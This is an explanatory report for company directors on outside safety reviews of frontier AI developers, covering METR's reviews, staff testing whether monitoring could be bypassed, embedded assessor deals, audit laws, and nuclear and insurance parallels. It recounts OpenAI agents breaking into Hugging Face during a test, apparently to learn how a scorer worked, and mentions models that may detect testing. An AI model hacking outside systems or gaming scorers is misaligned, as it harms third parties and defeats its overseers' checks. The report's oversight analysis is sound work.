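Outside groups have mostly tested models. In a typical example from July 2026, included in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its work, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share). It found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That should reassure a director only if those earlier models were safe enough, and it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's own tests and safeguards are any good.

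METR has checked Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe, looked for weaknesses in two companies' monitoring systems, and helped investigate a serious incident at OpenAI, but none of this work was a full compliance review.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In these reviews, METR assesses whether the evidence supports a claim Anthropic has made about a danger. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed in March 2026, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May.

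| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own | METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is low | The report generally presents its evidence clearly but needs more analysis in places |
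| May 2026 | There is a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development | The report does not adequately support this conclusion |

Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of both sabotage reports, along with other material, and also shared non-public material for the May review. People who rate published frameworks can see far less. Even so, METR wrote after the first review that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

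According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes AI-written summaries, METR generally agreed in the March review that the risk was low, but worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

The May review is the closest of the three to a public finding that a developer's risk process was inadequate, but it doesn't mean that METR thought the model was dangerous. If a company argued that its model cannot replace researchers because 20 employees said so in a survey, a reviewer might object that most of them had used the model for only a week. The employees could still be right, but the survey wouldn't show it. METR's finding is closer to an auditor declining to give an opinion for lack of evidence than to one giving an adverse opinion after finding that the accounts are wrong.

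A board that receives such a finding should ask management to supply the missing evidence or explain why it would go ahead without that evidence. Management doesn't have to do either, because Anthropic's executives have the final say on whether a Risk Report is adequate and can disagree with the reviewer.

The review also came too late to affect the model's release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR published its review on 8 May. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, but Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5. Unless METR sent Anthropic its comments earlier, directors would have had no outside opinion on the August report before that release.

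METR sensibly handles changes to a report during a review. It reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. METR expected the public report to resemble the March version, and said it would publish another review if later changes materially affected its opinions. Without such a rule, a company could get a favourable review and then change the report before publishing it.

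For the automated research report, METR recommends reading its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first sent it. Directors who want to know how good the company's process is should probably do the same. Management wrote the corrected report after an expert had pointed out the gaps, so the first version is better evidence of what it would have relied on without that help.

METR's comments may well have improved both reports. It is not publicly clear whether Anthropic's directors discussed the May finding, or whether the company changed a safeguard or delayed anything because of it.

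### Can an outsider beat the monitoring?

Developers increasingly rely on monitoring systems to catch AI agents that misbehave inside the company. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code.) In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring and security, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same with OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities.

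These exercises test whether a control works, much as the invented manufacturer's auditor tested the chief accountant's January comparison.

A safety committee can use the results of such an exercise without understanding every technical detail. It can ask how many vulnerabilities the testers found, how many the company has fixed, and when outsiders will test again. It should also ask which systems the testers left out, since the Anthropic exercise covered only some. Who can call for the exercise also matters. An Anthropic employee initiated the March one, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and a board that relies on employees to volunteer may not get another.

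The *Frontier Risk Report* covers dangers from the AI that companies use internally. The participating companies had no right to approve the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for the company's review and approval, but adds that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability. A director who reads an older METR report on a company's model should ask whether the report needed the company's approval.

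It is usually hard to see what a company did with an outside reviewer's advice. One partial exception is METR's October 2025 review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. METR published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up. A board could ask for a similar record after every review, listing each recommendation, management's answer, and a date for anything management agreed to do.

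### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI brought in two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. At first they had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

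METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each item would have taken about 194 hours, more than the 144 hours three people would have had if they each worked six eight-hour days. So the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

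METR concluded that the attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The motive matters to a board because it affects which repairs would help. If agents attack other companies to learn how a scorer works, hiding the answers more carefully won't stop them. But the conclusion about motive is less certain than the break-in itself, because it is based largely on AI analysis of a huge volume of material.

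The investigators explained only one incident. They did not review whether OpenAI had followed its framework or whether its safeguards in general were adequate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation, but an OpenAI director could ask management for its own list of incidents and find out which ones an outsider has examined.

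OpenAI's directors had particular reason to read the findings. When OpenAI restructured, its non-profit kept full control only over safety and security, and the non-profit's board includes the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that the non-profit must answer for how the company handled the incident.

OpenAI had already paused some training when METR published its findings on 26 August. Two days later, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, according to its *Path to Astra*. The dates alone don't show whether the committee had read a draft and decided that the risk was under control, or whether the restart had nothing to do with METR.

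### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, after Anthropic had promised something similar. Outside evaluators who work inside a company for a time are called embedded evaluators or assessors. The case for them is that many outside tests cover only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it.

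OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. An embedded assessor should also see how staff trained the model and what the model did inside the company.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four agreements with assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord. Two of the assessors, Transluce and Goodfire, are new to this report. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models as they work. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

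| Assessor | Task | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models, including unfinished versions, plus training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any its own tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, records of what it did, and monitoring records |
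| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse models from the inside during training, and help fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at a task. It can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

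Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence contradicts any of these, directors will learn something important about the company's safety case, though Apollo isn't judging the whole process.

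Transluce's task is closest to what the directors needed in the biological case, since Transluce will examine the tests as well as the scores. But it will examine only tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so a faulty biological test would be outside its remit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the first assessment will last six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. That one would cover how test results inform decisions to release models, which may be more useful to a safety committee than anything in the first.

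METR's assessment covers one training run, within which METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns. It had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than a review, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make models safer without giving the board an independent opinion.

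Zvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so a board that wants a compliance review will have to commission one separately. The board will also have to wait for the four assessors' results. Even if Apollo and Transluce had both started on the day of the announcement, Transluce would finish at the end of December 2026 and Apollo in mid-March 2027. A director asked to approve a release before then could know the aims of the assessments but not their findings.

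### What the assessors may see and say

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who is afraid of a manager can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence.

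Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Most people would expect employee-like access to include more than this. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

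Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

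*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe these limits essential to the pilot. This right is valuable because readers can discount a conclusion if they know what the assessor didn't see. But directors shouldn't have to rely on a public report with gaps. The restrictions on Apollo mostly protect OpenAI's secrets from outsiders, and OpenAI's board is not an outsider. The safety committee could ask for the unredacted report and for every statement that management declined to confirm.

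Transluce's terms are tighter in that, according to Zvi, it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Those models may be the company's most capable, so the committee should ask for those results as well.

In September OpenAI had also published seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them is to give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit. It works badly if the developer decides how long the repair takes, so the contract needs a deadline. Google's security researchers, for instance, normally give a software company 90 days.

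The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit access, especially when the assessor is a small organisation. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the risk of leaks is a weaker reason to let the company choose which employees an assessor may meet.

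### Embedded evaluators at other companies

Anthropic will embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this work, CNBC reported in October 2026. It is also discussing partial versions of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

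Accenture has many other clients, so it is unlikely to depend on the fee. But it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could hurt Accenture too. An audit committee would ask about a relationship like this before hiring an auditor.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators. Outsiders do test some of their models. In May 2026, for example, Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark for sabotage and for awareness of being tested. But in July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its safety framework. It also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

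### Who pays the assessors?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC. It can afford to refuse such payments because it has donors. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

OpenAI compensates some outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing time and says that this never depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised its terms. Such terms remove the direct incentive to report favourably, but an assessor may still want the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this concern with CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

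An assessor can have other commercial interests as well. Apollo Research said in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo may never sell Watcher to OpenAI, but a board should ask, because Apollo will be judging whether OpenAI's own monitoring works. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report by The Information that Zvi cites. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor that might get another offer worth billions from a developer has a financial interest much larger than its fee.

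OpenAI's protocols for the four assessments include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. The safety committee should see the disclosures itself, since the managers who chose the assessors may not be the best judges of whether a conflict matters.

Even a reviewer that takes no money depends on the company for access. METR's investigators could return to OpenAI only because OpenAI invited them back. They may not have softened their findings as a result, but a developer that dislikes a report can stop inviting the reviewer. A safety committee could reduce the pressure on reviewers by promising access for several reviews in advance.

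### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to working with them. According to Zvi, all three researchers had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

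Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while talking to an assessor. In that case, three questions matter, and outsiders can't answer them: whether the rule was reasonable, whether the employees knew how it applied, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed people for a similar breach that had nothing to do with assessors.

The dismissals could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI was right about the policy. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, so a board shouldn't simply accept his description. But it shouldn't rely on management's reassurances either, since employees who are afraid are unlikely to tell their managers.

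OpenAI's directors are in a better position to find out. They could hire a lawyer who does no other work for the company to read the messages, interview the three researchers and compare their treatment with earlier cases. It is not publicly known whether they have. They could also have the company tell all staff in writing what they may discuss with an assessor, and give staff a way to reach the safety committee directly if they think the limits are too strict.

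## Who could set the standard and approve the reviewers?

Developers have so far chosen their own assessors and negotiated what those assessors may see. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump under which every company that trains or deploys frontier models should have an outside auditor. They did not say who may serve as an auditor or what criteria to use. State legislatures, the European Union and members of Congress have each tried to answer some of these questions, and nuclear operators settled similar ones among themselves more than forty years ago.

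### The White House accord

The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks that the controls work.
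4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies routinely use independent testing in a similar way, as the National Law Review points out. The fourth layer matters most to directors because the auditor should report to them whether or not management likes the findings.

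The accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or testing methods, or on whether anyone outside the company sees the results. It names no auditors, puts no agency in charge and sets no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

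The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". In the biological case, the single-attempt test operated as the company intended, so an auditor could have truthfully reported this to the board even though the model was over the threshold. A safety committee that wants to know whether the controls are good enough has to ask for a separate assessment.

At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no date for finishing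 an audit.

A firm hired in December would start before the January standards are due. ISAE 3000 doesn't allow assurance without suitable criteria, so a careful firm might only be able to give advice or carry out agreed procedures. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, but they do not appear to have published any by early December. The January standards are "internal", so each company may write its own and keep them private.

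*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration drew up a voluntary framework for frontier models earlier in 2026 and did not publish it. If the accord's standards also stay private, outsiders who hear that a company passed its audit won't know what requirements it met.

Some audit firms want more rules. Desai (2026), who runs the firm that issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Another auditor argues in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both sell this kind of work and might gain from rules that favour established firms, but their concern is reasonable. Suppose one firm quotes $500,000 to repeat a developer's tests and another quotes $150,000 to read its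 records. Both can call the result an independent audit, and the accord gives the developer no reason to pay more.

The task force may recommend firmer measures. Its head, Jay Clayton, says the government must ensure the commitments turn into action, and he is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

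### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the company doesn't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

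California has since started to address the reviewers themselves. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency, with requirements on the organisations' expertise. AB 1405 calls for the same agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. Directors could use a registry to find auditors, but they would still need some way to judge how good those auditors are.

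Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits appear to mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework.

The table compares these laws with the accord, the EU's AI Act and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who approves examiners | What the examiner judges | Does the board get the result? |
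|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody yet, though the signatories have promised standards | Nobody | Whether controls operate as intended | Yes, through an independent committee |
| California SB 53 | The company, in its framework | No examiner required | Not applicable, though the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework | No examiner's report to receive |
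| California SB 813 (voluntary) and AB 1405 | Probably the verification organisations, within state requirements | The Government Operations Agency oversees them and would run the registry | The safety of AI systems and models | Only if the company takes part and passes it on |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the company, in its framework | Apparently nobody | Mainly compliance | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | The company, under state oversight | No examiner required | Not applicable | No examiner's report to receive |
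| EU AI Act | Lawmakers and the Code's drafters, but the company sets its own risk tiers | The European Commission, for experts it appoints | Compliance and the risk itself | Not automatically |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | The company writes the framework, and the standard for judging it is in dispute | The US Department of Commerce | Compliance at large developers, adequacy too at the very largest | Unclear |

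The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can order a company to add safeguards or take a model off the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

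The Commission can evaluate a model that it suspects poses a large-scale risk, even if the company has followed its own procedures. An evaluation could therefore find the flaw in the biological test. But the Commission normally deals with the company's managers and lawyers, so a safety committee should have a standing rule that it receives every request and finding from the AI Office within a few days.

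### An American bill on adequacy

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to giving directors an official answer on adequacy. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The opinion newsletter Amuse on X describes its terms in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Large developers would have an annual compliance audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework, if followed as written, would hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including when staff use a model internally.

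Alaga and colleagues use nearly the same words for the first criterion in their grading rubric. Under the bill, someone outside the company would therefore examine the right question, but they would still need to know what level of risk is acceptable. If Congress and the Commerce Department don't specify that level, each verification organisation might choose its own, and companies could look for a lenient organisation.

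The newsletter's main objection is that too few organisations may qualify, so waiting for a review could work like a ban. Suppose three organisations qualify and each can finish two full reviews a year. Those six reviews would be enough to review each of the five leading developers annually. But if each developer released four models a year and every release needed a full review, 20 reviews would be needed. The bill directs the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market for assessors every year, but the study wouldn't itself add assessors. An annual review with short checks before releases would need far fewer people than a full review of every release.

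OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that can easily afford an audit may not mind if its smaller competitors struggle to pay for one, but OpenAI's support doesn't make the idea bad. The bill looks unlikely to pass for now because, as Duball reports, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and has said that private audits alone aren't enough.

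### A standing board for audit standards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that writing audit standards for AI can do harm. They expect inconsistent standards that nobody follows to multiply while the technology keeps advancing. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to develop and keep revising audit methods and standards. They want audits to cover the whole development process as well as the finished system.

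A fixed standard could make things worse. For example, a 2024 standard might have required examiners to check whether testers had given a chatbot ten attempts at each biological question. Two years later, an attacker might give the whole job to an agent that searches the literature and corrects its own mistakes. A developer that still tested only a chatbot could pass the audit. Its directors would have a clean report on a danger that nobody had examined, and might ask fewer questions than if they had no report. If several standards existed, the developer could also choose the easiest.

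A standing board could change the rule when agents arrived. But the people who know most about testing frontier models tend to work for developers, or for organisations that want developers' cooperation, so the industry might capture the board. Accounting history suggests this is a serious problem. In 1993 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) proposed that companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from their profits. Technology companies fought the idea, and the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against it. FASB let companies disclose the cost in a note instead. It made the deduction compulsory only in 2004, after Enron and other scandals had weakened the opposition.

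FASB was still useful during those years, because an investor who read the note could work out the cost. An AI board could reduce the pressure by charging developers a compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, banning its members from holding shares in the companies, and publishing every comment it received, but these measures wouldn't protect it from Congress. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the AI task force, has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

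The stock option rule took more than ten years, so a permanent board does not guarantee quick revisions. The board could issue temporary rules in the meantime, but these can last too long. The PCAOB temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing standards in 2003, and some were still in use twenty years later. An AI board could put an expiry date on each rule. If the board had not replaced a rule by that date, examiners could keep using it but would have to say in their reports that it was out of date.

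Premature rules are a harder problem. If a board had required METR's standard scoring method before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the official result would have been 11.3 hours, a figure METR did not consider robust. The board could instead have required testers to report the result under every reasonable treatment of cheating. Rules about what testers must disclose are less likely to be wrong than rules about which score counts, and an examiner can check compliance just as easily.

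A board may also depend on work that nobody has done yet. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence, though they look like a list, and that the most important ones depend on steps the blueprint doesn't state. Audits seem to first require, among other things, trained examiners and agreed ways of giving them access.

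Manheim and colleagues argue persuasively that a standard is dangerous if nobody maintains it, but waiting for a complete institution would leave the accord's auditors with nothing to use. A short set of disclosure rules, with someone responsible for revising them each year, would be a reasonable start. California considered a more permanent body. In July 2026, SB 813 was still about a state "Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). When the governor signed it two months later, it was a law on verification organisations.

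An AI standards board could define how examiners estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and let a legislature or a publicly accountable regulator decide how much risk is acceptable. A board of testing experts should probably not make that decision, which a public commission made for nuclear plants.

### How nuclear operators judge one another

The nuclear industry found a way to grade the quality of safety work without reducing it to one number. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to INPO and helps fund it.

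About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some work for INPO, and others do similar jobs at other companies' plants. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance work and interview staff, then compare what they find with INPO's written performance objectives and criteria. These describe excellent practice, well beyond what the law requires. An experienced visitor might notice, for example, that a supervisor signs for checks he never watches.

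INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, discusses the findings with the plant's managers, and presents the results to the company's chief executive. Directors normally hear about the results from the chief executive. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO also uses the annual meeting of chief executives, where they learn how their plants compare. Chief executives may be able to ignore a technical report, but it is harder for them to ignore a poor ranking when their peers know about it.

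INPO's grades are confidential, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, takes them into account when it sets premiums for covering damage to plants. If one operator runs its reactor badly, the others may have to pay for the damage, so they want the insurer to be strict.

INPO has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about it until the NRC ordered the plant to close in March 1987. The NRC had learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter blaming the company's senior management, and by the spring of 1988 the company's chairman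 and president were leaving. The plant did not restart until 1989.

American reactors ran at under 60 percent of capacity on average around 1980, and at about 90 percent by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. But peer evaluation can miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had taken years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time.

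### Would peer evaluation work for AI?

AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to care about one another's safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, pressure for new rules grew across the industry. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation also covers several companies. But an AI developer can gain customers when a competitor has an accident, whereas most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies and hardly competed. They could let an engineer from another utility see almost everything with little commercial risk. Anthropic would take a much greater risk by letting an OpenAI engineer inspect it.

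INPO also operates alongside a regulator that enforces a legal minimum. The NRC decides whether a reactor may operate, so INPO's evaluators can concentrate on how well the company runs it. No American agency licenses frontier models this way. A peer group that found a developer's testing dangerously weak could tell the chief executive, but it would have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to if the company ignored the finding. The European Commission could act for models on the European market, so this condition is partly met.

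Experienced evaluators are also scarce. By the mid-1980s INPO could recruit people who had run reactors for many years and had seen what went wrong at other plants. Some AI staff have tested frontier models for several years, and METR and Apollo Research have worked with more than one developer, but nobody has a long record of which safety practices prevented disasters. Compulsory incident reports would help build that record if Clayton recommends them and they become law.

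Because there are only a handful of developers, their chief executives could easily meet and compare results. The small number also makes it tempting for a company to go easy on a competitor that will inspect it next year. INPO limits this by having its own staff lead the inspection teams, and an AI version would need to do the same. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that even the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development.

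The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate to organise peer evaluations, and Faisal says the task force will now communicate with the companies through it. But the Forum would need more independence from its members. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO, and warned against placing it inside their lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry still put its new Center for Offshore Safety there.

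Developers could begin with the tests for biological and cyber dangers, because details such as how testers handle refusals or how many attempts they allow are much less valuable to a competitor than training methods. A team with permanent staff and two or three peers could examine the tests in a secure room, grade them against written criteria, and give the results to the chief executive and the safety committee at the same time.

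### What insurers could demand

Insurers could create demand for audits without waiting for Congress. They already ask companies about their computer security before selling cyber insurance, and may refuse those with weak protections. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and outside audits against that standard. Its main customers are businesses that sell or use agents, so a frontier developer's directors can't use its audits to judge whether training and internal testing are safe.

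Ordinary insurance is also a weak incentive against catastrophes because the insurer's losses are capped. In the biological case above, there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion. But if the developer's policy pays at most $300 million, the insurer's average yearly loss is only $300,000. Reducing the chance of an attack to one in 10,000 would cut that loss to $30,000. The $270,000 saving is less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that the designers of the AI Assurance Levels estimate for even their most basic audit.

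An insurer that had to pay the full $100 billion would save an average of $90 million a year from the same improvement, enough to pay for a large team of examiners. But no single insurer would accept such a risk. In the nuclear industry, US law spreads part of the risk among reactor owners. If an accident costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers, every owner must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to insist on strict reviews of the others. Congress would almost certainly have to make membership compulsory, because the most careless company would have the least reason to join. But even if five developers each owed $10 billion, the pool would cover only half the damage in this example.

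The pool would also have to decide what to charge each member. With no record of catastrophes, it would have to base the price on the same contested tests and frameworks that directors find hard to judge.
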